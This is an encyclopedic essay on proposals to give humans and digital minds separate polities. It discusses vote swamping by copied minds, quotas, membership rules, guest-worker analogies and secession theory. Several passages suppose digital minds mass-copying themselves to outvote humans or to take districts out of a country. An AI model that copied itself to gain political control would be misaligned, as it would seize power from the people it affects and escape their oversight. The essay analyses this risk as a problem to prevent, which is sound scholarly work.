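# Separate polities for human and digital populations

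## The problem of copied voters and the proposal to separate

Proposals for separate human and digital polities address a problem in democratic theory. If computers one day host minds with a fair claim to citizenship, and anyone with enough hardware can copy those minds, digital citizens could outvote humans in any electorate the two share. A polity is a population with its own government and membership rules. Humans would keep one polity, digital minds would govern another, and the two would deal with each other through a joint council, a treaty or ordinary diplomacy between states.

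The idea is new, and little has been written about it. It appears mostly in a few paragraphs of works on other subjects, such as the ethics of creating digital minds or the economics of brain emulation. The questions it raises are much older. Human populations have federated, seceded and partitioned territory for centuries, and political scientists have long studied why some settlements between unequal powers hold while others end in war.

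### What copying does to a vote

A digital mind is a computer system that matters morally for its own sake, so hurting it would be wrong even if its owner didn't object. It could be an AI or an emulation (em), which is a software copy of the workings of a particular human brain.

Philosophers dispute what it takes to matter in this way. Most point to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) instead follow the political philosopher John Rawls, who counted as a person anyone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good (roughly, an idea of what makes a life worth living that one can form, revise and pursue). They argue that a machine could have both capacities without feeling anything, and that it would then be a political equal and not just something to protect from harm. They doubt that any current system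 qualifies.

Mattering morally is not enough to give a being the vote, since dogs matter morally and do not vote. The voting problem concerns only digital minds that can understand and want citizenship, and it begins only when a state grants them citizenship.

Once digital minds can vote, the speed at which they reproduce becomes a problem. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that software can be copied exactly and almost instantly if the hardware exists, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime. A copied mind also skips the roughly eighteen years a human baby needs to become a voter, because it is an adult on its first day.

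Suppose a country with 10 million human voters gives digital minds the vote, and their number reaches 1 billion. Humans would then cast 10 million of 1.01 billion votes, or 0.99%. Starting from a single enfranchised program, digital voters would outnumber human ones after 24 doublings and exceed 1 billion after 30. If the copies doubled every day and the machines to run them already existed, this would take a month. The resulting loss of human electoral control is called swamping here.

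Humans can lose control well before they become a minority. Copies of one mind start with the same opinions and may keep them. Suppose the 10 million humans split 52 to 48 on some question, a margin of 400,000 votes. If 400,001 copies, about 4% of the electorate, all voted with the smaller side, they would reverse the result. Lucius Caviola of Cambridge Digital Minds, a research group, has added that digital minds may have psychologies outside the human range. Some might hold to an ideology more fanatically than any human has, and gain disproportionate influence for their numbers.

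The arithmetic assumes that digital voters would side against human ones, and they might not. Shulman and Bostrom stress how varied digital minds could be, with some differing from each other more than a human mind differs from a cat's. A billion voters who disagreed about everything would not vote as a bloc. But many of them might agree about transfer payments and the system of property rights, which humans who could no longer compete for work would live on. Shulman and Bostrom write that, by ordinary democratic principles, a digital supermajority would be entitled to political control, including control over both.

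Their example is a universal basic income. If digital minds qualify for it and keep multiplying, an equal payment per head has to fall below what a human needs to survive, towards what it costs to run a program. Distributing the money according to how much each recipient benefits is worse for humans, since the money that keeps a person alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. None of this requires malice, or even unfamiliar values. Caviola makes the same point about emulations, which would begin with human values. A voter who cares about welfare in general, and sees that the same budget could produce much more of it elsewhere, may come to regard biological humans as an expensive cause.

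Digital voters would also be hard to count. "One person, one vote" works only if officials can tell where one person ends and the next begins. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that an artificial person could split into any number of duplicates, merge them back into one agent, or restore itself from a saved copy. They see no clear answer to how many persons such a system contains, and therefore to how many votes it should have. No current electoral law prohibits a program from copying itself a thousand times the day before an election and merging the copies the day after.

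### Two remedies inside a single electorate

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that will reliably support a given cause, society must "either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate such creation".

One way to change the voting rule, suggested in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, is to make anyone who duplicates themselves share their voting power with the copies. If a billion digital voters descend from a million originals, and each family of copies shares one vote, humans in the example keep 10 million of the 11 million votes. Copying no longer gains anyone extra votes. But the rule has awkward results. A woman who emulates her own brain ends up with half a vote. Two copies that have lived apart for fifty years, with different friends and opposite politics, still have to split one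 vote. And a company can get round the rule by training new minds from scratch, or by altering each copy just enough to call it an original, so the rule's effect depends on how different a copy must be before the law treats it as a new person.

A cruder alternative is to give each digital vote less weight. For ten million humans to hold half the voting power against a billion digital citizens, each digital vote must count for a hundredth of a human one. If the digital population grows a hundredfold, the weight has to fall to a ten-thousandth. A constitution that keeps adjusting the weight in effect gives each population a fixed half of the power, however many members it has, which is already partway to separation.

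The other remedy leaves voting rights unchanged and limits the creation of digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom mention requiring creators to post a bond before making a new mind, large enough to meet its needs, and issuing permits under a quota. In the example, a quota that protected human control would have to keep the number of digital citizens below 10 million, and lower still if they voted together. Enforcing it would be intrusive because a mind can be created on any sufficiently powerful computer. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to know what such computers are running, including privately owned ones.

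Regulation could also focus less on how many minds people make and more on what those minds want. Shulman and Bostrom suggest the possibility of a digital supermajority designed to value the protection of humans and to pass that value on to its successors. Such a majority would not harm humans even if it outvoted them. But Shulman and Bostrom worry that it may be wrong to engineer someone's preferences to make them consent to their place in the social order, and compare this to doing the same to a child.

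Both remedies treat digital citizens differently from human ones, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether that is akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. They test this by imagining humans with the same powers. If people could pour garden waste into a reactor and take out a baby every few minutes, human societies would surely limit how many babies anyone made. If people could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most clones. If humans would accept a restriction on themselves under those conditions, applying it to digital minds is not mere prejudice. The test seems a good one, but it justifies only rules that respond to copying, not a rule that reduces the voting power of a digital mind that has never copied itself and never will.

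### Moving the boundary of the electorate

Separation instead has humans and digital minds vote in different elections, without limiting the number of digital minds or discounting their votes. The human polity keeps one person, one vote among humans, and the digital polity decides how to count its own votes.

People already accept among themselves that a group's size gives it power within a political community but does not determine the community's boundaries. India has nearly fifty times the population of Nepal, and hardly anyone thinks this is a reason for Indians to vote in Nepalese elections.

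The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Indians already have their own country. Digital minds would come into existence inside human countries, on machines that humans own, and many would work there from the start. Shulman and Bostrom raise this difficulty when discussing a principle that favours members of one's own community over strangers. The principle would not exclude digital minds who had become part of society as administrators, advisers, factory workers or personal assistants, and humans may have closer ties to those minds than to people on the far side of the globe. To these digital minds, separation could look more like a country refusing citizenship to people born there than like a border between two nations.

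Digital minds would have some reasons of their own for wanting separate institutions. Their law would have to deal with matters that human law barely touches. Bostrom and Shulman write that, for a population of software, piracy can amount to kidnapping and a computer break-in can be mass murder. They also think it likely that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human brains. At a thousand times human speed, a four-year parliament would last four thousand subjective years, so no electoral calendar could suit both humans and digital minds.

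Separation also doesn't solve the problem of copied voters within the digital polity. If that polity adopts one person, one vote, whichever member copies itself fastest will gain control, unless copies have to share votes or quotas limit reproduction. Without either rule, its human neighbours will have to deal with a state controlled by a single lineage of copies.

### The proposals so far

Caviola gave the most explicit version of the proposal in 2025 and marked it as speculative. Digital minds that want self-determination would have full control of their own jurisdiction, and humans would hold exclusive political authority in theirs. Caviola suggests that humans keep Earth and digital minds take the rest of the accessible universe. Digital minds could visit human territory, work there and take part in its economy under certain restrictions, much as foreigners do now, but they would have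 no vote or other political influence there. Humans could still own AI systems that have no moral status.

Caviola cites as precedent the restraint that strong states show towards weak ones. The United States, he argues, could invade Canada but doesn't, out of respect for sovereignty and international norms. He concedes that realists in international relations, who explain restraint by power and interest, would read the case differently. He also raises a more serious doubt about his proposal, which is that digital minds may be super-beneficiaries, beings that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. If a small, peaceful nation consumed vast natural wealth, at trillions of dollars per citizen, while others went without, some people would think it right to intervene, and a digital polity might see Earth the same way.

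The sketch is only a few paragraphs long and leaves much out. It has no rule for deciding who is a digital mind and who is a human, which matters most for emulations of living citizens. It includes no common institutions and no court. It also doesn't explain how the separation would begin. The first digital minds will run on computers on Earth, which the proposal reserves for humans, so somebody will have to decide when they leave and who pays. Research on where a digital state could be located has barely begun. The Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, a research and policy lab, lists a project on what AI "persons" could mean for statehood in places where humans can hardly live, such as the ocean depths, space and countries that have gone under water.

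Two other well-known scenarios divide the world without dividing government. The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve possible futures with advanced AI. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises one of them, "libertarian utopia", as a world where humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live together in peace "thanks to property rights". In the book, the land has three kinds of zone: machine zones hold computing and robotic industry, human-only zones exclude machines of human-level intelligence or above, and mixed zones admit everyone. The scenario relies on ownership alone, so it has no electorate that anyone could swamp. But it leaves open who makes the property law, who judges disputes under it, and why minds far more capable than humans would keep respecting human titles to land.

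The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) forecasts, but does not propose, a world in which humans and emulations ("ems") live apart without anyone having decreed it. Ems crowd into a few extremely dense cities, largely because they run so fast that they find even short communication delays tedious. Humans live on the outskirts, mostly on the returns from what they own. Hanson thinks they would be fairly safe there because ems would rely on the same property law. The forecast does not specify the constitutional relation between an em city and the country around it. If the city is still part of that country, its residents may claim the national vote, and the swamping problem returns in full.

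Howells-Whitaker and Lazar approach separation through the theory of justice, and raise it only as a question. They think artificial persons cannot simply be given the rights humans now have, because Rawls framed those rights for creatures who are mortal, embodied and roughly equal in power. They ask whether one constitution would cover both humans and artificial persons, or whether the two would deal with each other as separate groups under "something like the law of peoples". The phrase refers to Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which sets out principles for relations between whole societies, such as independence, keeping treaties and non-intervention. They also ask whether a human could opt into the constitution for artificial persons, or an artificial person into the human one, and whether each group would need its own principles of justice with some points of constitutional contact.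 They say they cannot begin to answer these questions.

Rawls's theory would need adapting in any case, because his peoples already have a territory and a government when they meet to agree on principles, and artificial persons would have neither. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also identify a problem for the stability of a treaty. Rawls thought that justice applies where people are similar enough in strength that none can dominate the rest, and where each needs the others. Artificial persons may not need humans. If so, the two groups would have little to gain from a common life, which is a reason to separate them but equally a reason to doubt that the stronger would keep its bargains with the weaker.

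### From one electorate to full partition

These ideas differ in how much government the two populations would still have in common. The table runs from the most to the least.

| Form | Who elects the government that rules humans | What the populations share |
|---|---|---|
| Shared electorate | All citizens, with equal votes | One state |
| Shared state with adjusted votes | All citizens, but copies share votes or digital votes weigh less | One state |
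| Federation | Humans elect their own unit's government; both populations elect the central one | A central government that rules directly over citizens in its own fields |
| Confederation | Humans only | A common body that acts through the two governments and has only the powers they lend it |
| Partition with a treaty | Humans only | Agreed rules between two sovereign states |
| Full partition | Humans only | Nothing beyond what any two foreign states share |

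Partition here means dividing one state or territory into separate sovereign states. A federation of humans and digital minds would be a two-unit federation, with no third member to break a tie.

Digital voters could swamp human voters in a federation, but not in a confederation. A federal government rules humans directly, and if digital citizens help elect it by head count, they will control it. The drafters of a federal constitution could give the two polities equal weight in the central government regardless of population, or give each a veto over common decisions. Either rule would protect humans from being outvoted but expose them to deadlock. In a confederation or any looser arrangement, digital citizens do not vote for any government with authority over humans, so any danger comes from the digital state's power rather than its votes.

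The scale leaves open where each population lives. Each could have its own land, as in Caviola's scheme. Or the two could live together under the personality principle, which means that a person's law and government depend on the polity they belong to, not where they are. A digital mind running on a server in Lisbon would then answer to the digital government, while the human technician beside it would answer to the Portuguese government.

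Caviola's proposal belongs near the bottom of the table because it is a partition with enough of a treaty to cover visits and work. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not choose between the upper and lower parts of the table. Tegmark's and Hanson's scenarios have no fixed place in it, because property lines and city limits are compatible with every row.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

No AI system votes anywhere, and American law recognises none as a legal person, meaning something that can hold rights and duties in its own name. Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills to deny AI legal personhood, according to Heather Alexander, a citizenship law researcher at the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, and Caviola in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Four of these bills have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Idaho's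 came first and denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects", but its supporters were mainly reacting to campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals. Later bills aim at AI directly. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, many of them share near-identical wording, their sponsors cite religion, corporate liability and child safety, and they have met hardly any organised opposition.

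These statutes change little in the short run, since AI systems had no rights to lose. They mainly constrain judges, who might otherwise recognise AI personhood case by case before any legislature had considered the matter. They would also hinder separation. Utah's law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for an AI. A citizen of a digital polity visiting Utah could not sign a lease in its own name, so a settlement with open borders would have to override or repeal such laws.

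Alexander and Caviola think the bans are premature. They share the worry that a single company could create great numbers of digital "persons" with a right to vote, but they think a narrow ban on AI voting would address it better than a ban on every kind of legal status. They also suggest that taking part in a democracy as voters might draw AI agents towards human norms of civic duty. This counts against separation, because digital minds that voted only among themselves would miss that influence.

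Other governments are moving the opposite way, towards giving AIs corporate status, though not the vote. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined a scheme for "non-human corporations" in June. Delaware, home to a large share of American companies, is exploring an entity similar to a limited liability company that an AI agent alone would run. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, points out that American companies can spend money to influence elections, and that an AI in charge of one could do the same without casting a vote. Any separation that barred digital minds from voting in human elections but let them own human companies would still allow them this influence, which is presumably why Caviola's version rules out other forms of political influence as well.

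In 2025, Caviola and the philosopher Bradford Saad collected expert forecasts of public support for giving digital minds rights. The experts expected that within ten years of the first digital minds, roughly half of citizens would support basic protections against harm for them, and about a third would support more extensive civil rights. These are guesses about opinion after an event that may never happen, but a third of citizens would be a large enough minority to keep the question in politics.

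The firmest opposition comes from Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. In *The Rights Monster*, a working paper released on 2 December, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that personhood for AI would be unjustified and disastrous. They hold that human-like rights require a unified consciousness that lasts over time and belongs to one particular self. In their view, present AI systems probably have no consciousness, and any they did have would be of the wrong kind, especially since developers run them in swarms. They also argue that almost any legal right given to AIs would become a means of obtaining more. Hoel gives copied voters as one example of where this would end, arguing that AIs with the vote "would rapidly outweigh all human votes".

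Their recommendations include keeping natural persons in control of AI systems and building what they call "qualiaphobic" networks, with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. This is Bostrom and Shulman's second remedy with the quota set to zero. If it worked, there would be no digital citizens to swamp other voters and no need for a second polity. But it would have to work everywhere, because a mind that one careless or idealistic developer creates can be running as a thousand copies in another country the same afternoon. It also doesn't address emulations, which would carry over whatever in a human brain makes someone a person. Refusing to build conscious machines avoids the question of separation and offers no guidance to a society that has already built them.

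## Who would belong to which polity

A society that wants separate polities for humans and digital minds must first decide which residents belong to each. States establish which humans belong to them through paperwork that begins at birth. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain that registration establishes a legal identity, which makes it possible to obtain a nationality, without which nobody can vote or hold office. They suggest starting digital minds on the same path with an "existence certificate".

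Issuing the certificate and assigning a nationality are separate decisions. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) treat being a natural person as a fact that the state recognises rather than creates, whereas a company exists only because someone registered it. Philosophers disagree about how to tell whether a machine is a natural person, but Alexander and Simon think the law can manage without agreement, as it did with refugees. The drafters of the 1951 Refugee Convention disagreed deeply about who a refugee was, yet they settled on an imperfect definition that has been in use for 75 years.

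Suppose officials can recognise a digital person. They could then assign it to a polity by the kind of mind it is, by where its hardware stands, by its origin, or by its own choice. Four cases bring out the differences:

- A citizen has her brain scanned and lives on as an upload after her body dies.
- An emulation has two human children who are still at school.
- An AI works as a single agent on servers in Ireland and Canada at once.
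- A human who has no wish to be uploaded wants to join the digital polity.

| Rule | Uploaded citizen | Emulation with human children | AI in two countries | Human applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Loses human citizenship | Foreigner to the children | Digital polity | Refused |
| Location | Stays a citizen while the server stays | With the children while the server stays | No clear answer | Must move to digital territory |
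| Origin, by descent | Stays a citizen | With the children | Digital polity, if trained from scratch | Refused |
| Choice | Decides for herself | Decides for itself | Decides once, if it can agree with itself | Free to join |

### Kind and location

Sorting by kind puts biological humans in one polity and minds that run on computers in the other. Copying, merging or moving digital minds doesn't change which polity they belong to, because the result is still digital. This rule protects the human electorate better than any other, since even a billion copies of a digital mind would add no voters to it.

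The rule would be hard on people who change from human to digital. A citizen who uploads would become a foreigner despite having the same memories, husband and mortgage, and would have no vote on the schools their children attend. The rule also gives no clear answer for people who change gradually. If surgeons replace a patient's failing brain tissue with electronics, a little more each year, officials must at some point pick an arbitrary date to declare the patient digital. The Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship already has a research project on the law of brain implants and "blended human-digital minds".

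To enforce the rule, officials would have to scan people's heads for hardware. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object to a similar test, which would check whether an agent that behaves like a person can also feel. They think a liberal state insults its members when it makes their standing depend on an inspection of their inner states. A scan for hardware is less intrusive than a test for feelings, but its result would matter just as much.

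A rule based on location is closer to how most law works now, but software moves easily. A hosting company that shifts its load overnight to wherever electricity is cheapest would change its customers' nationality without telling them. Anyone who wanted to swing a human election could rent servers in human territory and copy voters onto them the week before, so the rule alone would not prevent digital voters from swamping human ones.

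An AI that runs partly in Ireland and partly in Canada cannot be assigned to a polity by location. Alexander and colleagues point out that even one instance of a present-day system sometimes uses computing power from several countries. They also cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked which authority has jurisdiction over a robot whose body is in one town and whose thinking happens on a server somewhere else. Officials could go by where most of the computation takes place, but that can change from one second to the next.

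### Origin and choice

A rule of origin assigns a mind its membership when it comes into existence, as citizenship by birth does. A register records who made the mind, where, and from what. An AI that runs in two countries therefore has one membership, however many servers it uses.

Which polity a mind belongs to depends largely on what counts as its origin. If a mind takes the nationality of its maker, any company in human territory can create citizens of the human polity. If citizenship follows descent, an upload inherits the citizenship of the person whose brain it came from, and a mind trained from scratch belongs to the digital polity. Descent keeps uploads and emulations in the same polity as their families, but it also admits their copies. BBVA OpenMind's *immigration and citizenship* notes that every democratic state automatically gives citizenship to a child born there to resident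 citizens. A copy that an uploaded citizen makes of herself in her own country has much the same claim. A single upload who kept copying herself could therefore create enough citizens to outnumber the human polity's other voters.

Merging produces minds with a parent in each polity. Updating is harder to classify. Developers change their models constantly, and Alexander and colleagues see no clear line between an individual that has learned something and a new individual that has replaced it. A replacement would have a new origin, possibly in another country.

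An origin register in one country would also have effects abroad. According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a state could certainly give AI systems some kind of legal personality, and other states would probably recognise it. Something similar already happens with property. Swiss law has no trusts of its own, as Network Nations' *Meta Jurisdictions* points out, but Swiss firms administer trusts created under foreign law, which Switzerland recognises under an international convention. One permissive country could therefore create digital persons that other countries had to accept as persons, though not as citizens.

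Under a rule of choice, every mind declares which polity it belongs to. The upload and the emulation can therefore choose for themselves, and this is the only rule that lets the human applicant in without requiring a new body or address. But each new copy of a mind can also choose, so a billion copies might join the human polity. And if the AI in two countries loses the connection between its halves for a year, they may declare for different polities before they merge again.

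Human states manage their population numbers by leaving people broadly free to exit but giving outsiders no general right to enter. On that model, anyone could leave either polity but would need the other's consent to join it. Some minds would then have no polity. Alexander and colleagues want the United Nations to guide the registration of AI systems partly to prevent such gaps, since no world court has jurisdiction over who gets a legal identity.

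Membership in the digital polity might mean little to humans who opted in. Each would have one vote among perhaps a billion. If digital citizens ran a thousand times faster than humans and held elections every four years by their own clock, a human member would have to vote every 35 hours or let a program do it. Members who kept living in the human polity would also still be subject to its laws, but as foreigners. The option still matters as a safeguard, because it shows that membership doesn't depend on biology. It might also attract people who only want to pay less tax.

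None of the four rules works alone. The best combination is probably origin by descent for a mind's initial membership, free exit, and entry by consent, with dual membership for people who have real ties to both sides. BBVA OpenMind's essay argues that democratic states should normally allow dual citizenship where someone has a legitimate connection to both countries. The upload and the emulation clearly have such a connection. Human states can allow dual citizenship freely because a citizen of both France and Morocco cannot be copied. Digital minds can be, so the human polity would have to attach its vote to the original citizen, so that a woman with a thousand copies kept one human vote for all of them.

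### Membership without territory

Every rule except location follows the personality principle (government by membership rather than by place), which socialists in the Habsburg empire worked out in detail. Karl Renner published his version, *State and nation*, in Vienna in 1899 under the pseudonym Synopticus.

Germans, Czechs, Poles and many other peoples lived in Austria-Hungary, often in the same town. Some reformers wanted to divide the empire into national provinces. Karl Renner saw that no province would contain only one nation, according to an article from the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, so he separated the nation from the state. The state would look after the territory and its security. A nation would be an association of people, wherever they lived, and would run its own schools and cultural life. Adults would declare their nationality in a register, and those registered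 would elect their nation's governing bodies. Otto Bauer took up the plan in 1907 and wrote of organising nations "not in territorial bodies but in simple association of persons". Arzoz (2020) notes that Renner intended the theory for any multinational state, although he built the details around the Austrian half of the empire.

Assigning membership by register rather than by territory suits digital minds better than it suited Czechs, who each lived in one place. Programs belonging to both polities could share a data centre, or even a chip, so no border could separate them. A register would work wherever a program was running, and it would give an AI on two continents a single government to answer to and to complain to. Network Nations describes a related present-day idea, in which scattered communities with voluntary citizenship want to govern themselves without claiming land. They would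 hold property through trusts and foundations in several countries, and if one country turned hostile they would move that part of the structure elsewhere.

Renner and Bauer aimed for something narrower than is needed here. In *Otto Bauer (1881–1938)*, Czerwińska-Schupp (2017) lists the restriction of autonomy to culture among the ideas Bauer took from Renner. Renner also kept territorial units for shared economic and social interests, and Czerwińska-Schupp thinks critics can fairly accuse him of mixing the two principles. Humans would fear being outvoted by the digital population on taxes, property and electricity, and Renner left such matters to common institutions. A digital polity with power only over its own schools and customs would therefore not solve the swamping problem.

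The Austrian province of Moravia came closer to a solution in 1905 by putting Czech and German voters on separate rolls and fixing the number of seats each roll filled, so neither group could gain seats by growing. But the rolls encouraged disputes about who belonged on which. Activists fought over the nationality of schoolchildren, and officials sometimes overrode the parents' declarations. A polity whose members could copy themselves would give people much stronger reasons to cheat.

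A program registered with a distant government still needs a machine and a power supply, and whoever controls the building where the machine sits can switch it off.

### Workers without a vote

Digital minds that work among humans will be subject to many human laws, wherever they hold citizenship. Caviola's proposal would let them work in human territory but never vote there. States have long run guest-worker programmes on the same terms, and the political philosopher Michael Walzer made the best-known case against such programmes in *Spheres of Justice* (1983).

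Walzer begins with the metics of ancient Athens, resident foreigners who did much of the city's work and had to help defend it. Neither they nor their children had political rights. He then turns to countries such as Switzerland and West Germany in the early 1970s, which recruited foreigners for jobs that locals avoided. Each worker's visa was tied to one employer, and workers who lost their jobs had to leave the country. Foreigners soon made up 10 to 15% of the industrial workforce.

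Defenders of the system described such a country as open economically, like a neighbourhood, and closed politically, like a club. Walzer answers that the economy and politics cannot be kept apart. The labour market worked as it did only because the state denied these workers political rights and could deport them. They were subjects of the state as well as parties to a contract, and Walzer calls the citizens who ruled them "a band of citizen-tyrants".

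Although the workers agreed to come, Walzer thinks consent given once is enough for a sale but not for government, because a government keeps changing the rules. He concludes that a democracy may decline to invite foreign workers but must put any it does invite on a path to citizenship. Wellman, in *Guest Workers*, calls this a conditional duty and notes that the European states in question have since revised their policies. Supporters of guest-worker schemes still object that if a state may keep foreigners out altogether, it may also offer them something less than citizenship, which many would gladly accept. This objection is fair for a worker on a two-year contract but much weaker for someone who has spent thirty years in the country.

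Digital workers would make the problem larger than Walzer had in mind. If 1 million of them started work beside 10 million humans, and their number doubled every year while the human population stayed level, they would outnumber the humans within four years.

| Years after the start | Digital workers | Share of all residents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 9% |
| 1 | 2 million | 17% |
| 2 | 4 million | 29% |
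| 3 | 8 million | 44% |
| 4 | 16 million | 62% |
| 5 | 32 million | 76% |

After five years, the 24% of residents who are human hold every vote. South Africa's apartheid government defended a similar imbalance by making Black workers citizens of nominally separate "homelands".

If the growth came from copying workers already in the country, at least 31 million of those 32 million workers would never have crossed a border. Walzer thought no argument from contract could justify excluding the metics' children, who had agreed to nothing. Unlike those children, each copy remembers agreeing, but this probably does little to justify excluding them, because the original accepted terms for one worker in a small foreign workforce, and the copies live under those terms as part of a majority that cannot vote.

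The comparison with guest workers fails in one important way, because digital workers might have a rich and powerful state behind them, while Turkish labourers in West Germany could expect little help from their own government. Walzer concedes in a footnote that his argument may not apply to privileged guests such as visiting professors, who can call on their home governments for protection. If digital workers could do the same, the humans around them might need protection instead.

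### Who should have a say

Walzer's argument relies on a view about who is entitled to a vote. Democratic theorists mainly consider two such views. The all-affected principle is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The all-subjected principle is that everyone who has to obey the resulting law should have a say.

The all-affected principle gives everyone affected by a decision a say in it, largely regardless of borders. Digital minds abroad would lose computing time if the human polity taxed electricity exports, and humans would lose crops if the digital polity built solar collectors that shaded farmland, so each population would be entitled to a say in the other's decision. If every affected individual had an equal vote, a billion digital minds would outvote 10 million humans on the humans' own electricity tax. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued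 in 2007 that, taken seriously, the principle would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. One can soften it by weighting votes according to what each person stands to lose. This helps humans when their survival is at stake, but much less if digital minds turn out to be super-beneficiaries, who could claim to lose more than a human does from the same cut in supply.

Separation is easier to justify under the all-subjected principle. A digital mind that lives under its own government's law has no claim to vote in human elections, however much those elections affect it. But Caviola's rule for visiting workers conflicts with the principle once their stay becomes long, because they have to obey human law every day. Registering them under the personality principle would reduce the conflict. Human law would bind them on fewer subjects if the digital polity's law governed their contracts,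 families and crimes against each other, but they would still have to obey human law on fire safety, traffic and the use of the power grid.

Arash Abizadeh, another political theorist, argued in 2008 that border controls coerce the foreigners they keep out, so a state owes those foreigners a say in its border policy. David Miller replied that stopping someone from entering one place is different from forcing them to do something. If Abizadeh is right, the two polities would have to set the rules of entry jointly, whereas on Miller's view each could set its own.

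### Possible replies

The human polity could send digital workers home before they had stayed long enough to acquire a claim to citizenship. According to Dissent's *Equal Rights for Foreign Resident Workers?*, the political theorist Joseph Carens thinks this takes perhaps five or ten years, because long membership in a society creates a moral right to citizenship. A four-year permit would stay within that limit. Walzer anticipated this and ruled out permanently excluding a class of workers, even if its individual members keep changing. Digital workers could also get around the permit limit, since a departing worker could send back a copy with all its memories and a new permit. Someone would also have to decide whether to count calendar years or the years a worker experiences, since a worker running at a thousand times human speed would live through five years in under two days.

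The human polity could cap entry. If it admitted no more than 1 million digital workers and prohibited copying on its territory, they would stay at 9% of residents. Inspectors might find it easier to cap computing power than to count minds that split and merge, though better software would then fit more workers under the same cap. A cap would reduce the number of residents without a vote but would not enfranchise any of them, so it addresses the fear of swamping better than it addresses Walzer's objection to excluding resident workers from citizenship.

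Remote work does more to meet Walzer's objection. A digital accountant that stays on hardware in its own polity and sends its work across the border is a foreign supplier, and few people think foreign suppliers should vote. Network Nations suggests that an AI could do business through a legal "avatar", such as a trust, which could sign contracts, hold property and be sued, with collateral set aside to pay for any harm. This arrangement works well for accounting and software but badly for nursing and construction, because a robot at a bedside or on a building site has to follow local law wherever its mind is running. Distance also rules out some remote work. A signal takes more than two and a half seconds to go to the Moon and back, which is too slow for surgery.

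Walzer himself demands naturalisation, but it brings back the original problem. In the example above, with a five-year wait, naturalised digital voters would outnumber humans in the ninth year. If copies inherited their original's years of residence, all 32 million could qualify at the end of the fifth year. With a quota of 50,000 new digital citizens a year, it would take two centuries to match 10 million humans, provided the new citizens gave up copying themselves or shared one vote with their copies. An open path to citizenship therefore depends on the same restrictions that separation was supposed to make unnecessary, although they would apply only to minds that had chosen to join.

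Walzer also allowed an alternative to citizenship. The workers' home country could negotiate a treaty that listed their rights and had to be renewed periodically, so that their own government represented them in decisions about how they lived. A strong digital polity could probably obtain good terms for its citizens, but a mind copied in human territory and never registered anywhere would have no government to negotiate for it.

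## Whether separation may be imposed or must be chosen

Before membership rules can assign anyone to a second polity, that polity must exist, and somebody needs the right to create it. Digital minds could seek to leave, as Norway did when it left Sweden in 1905. Humans could expel them, as Malaysia expelled Singapore in 1965. Or both could agree to separate, as Czech and Slovak leaders did when they dissolved Czechoslovakia at the end of 1992. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession*, philosophers most need a theory of departure without the other side's consent, because it is more common than departure by agreement and more likely to cause large-scale violence.

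Separation by agreement raises the fewest objections. Even the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who allows secession in very few circumstances, accepts it when it is negotiated. But the Czech and Slovak leaders who agreed to divide Czechoslovakia never held a referendum, so their agreement did not show that the people they represented wanted the split. The first digital minds would have no leaders, so a human government could not reach an agreement with them until they had a way to choose representatives.

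### When digital minds ask to leave

Buchanan's view is called remedial because it treats secession as a last resort against serious injustice. He names three injustices that justify leaving without the state's consent: large-scale violations of basic human rights, unjust annexation of territory, and persistent breach of agreements on self-government. Conscious programs would have a right to leave a state that let owners torment or delete them at will. Annexation would not apply, since digital minds would never have held territory for humans to take. Broken agreements might justify secession if humans granted digital minds a self-governing district and then took back its powers.

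On this view, digital minds with secure lives and equal rights could not secede merely because they preferred to govern themselves. The philosopher Michel Seymour's *Secession as a remedial right* (2007) accepts this limit on secession but argues that nations also have a general right to self-determination. If digital minds were a nation, they could demand self-government within the state, but not a state of their own.

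Giving digital minds votes worth a hundredth of a human vote would be a hard case. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) includes disenfranchisement among ten wrongs that a company could do to a digital mind with human abilities, because such a mind has an interest in shaping the rules it lives under. A discounted vote is a milder version of the same wrong and probably falls short of the grave violations on Buchanan's list.

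Speetzen and Wellman, in *Choice Theories of Secession*, define choice theories as those on which some groups may secede at their own discretion. These groups need not have suffered an injustice. In Christopher Wellman's version, a majority in part of a state's territory must vote to leave, the leavers must be willing and able to run a functioning state, and the state they leave must still be able to function. He reasons that a state's claim to territory depends on what it does there, such as keeping order and protecting rights. If the residents can do this themselves, and the state can function without the territory, they should be allowed to leave if they want to.

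Copying makes the majority requirement almost useless, because digital citizens could swamp the vote on separation itself, and separation was supposed to prevent swamping. Suppose a data centre houses 100,000 digital citizens in a district with 20,000 human residents. The digital citizens can already outvote their neighbours and take the district out of the country. By making enough copies of themselves, they could do the same anywhere someone would rent them a server hall.

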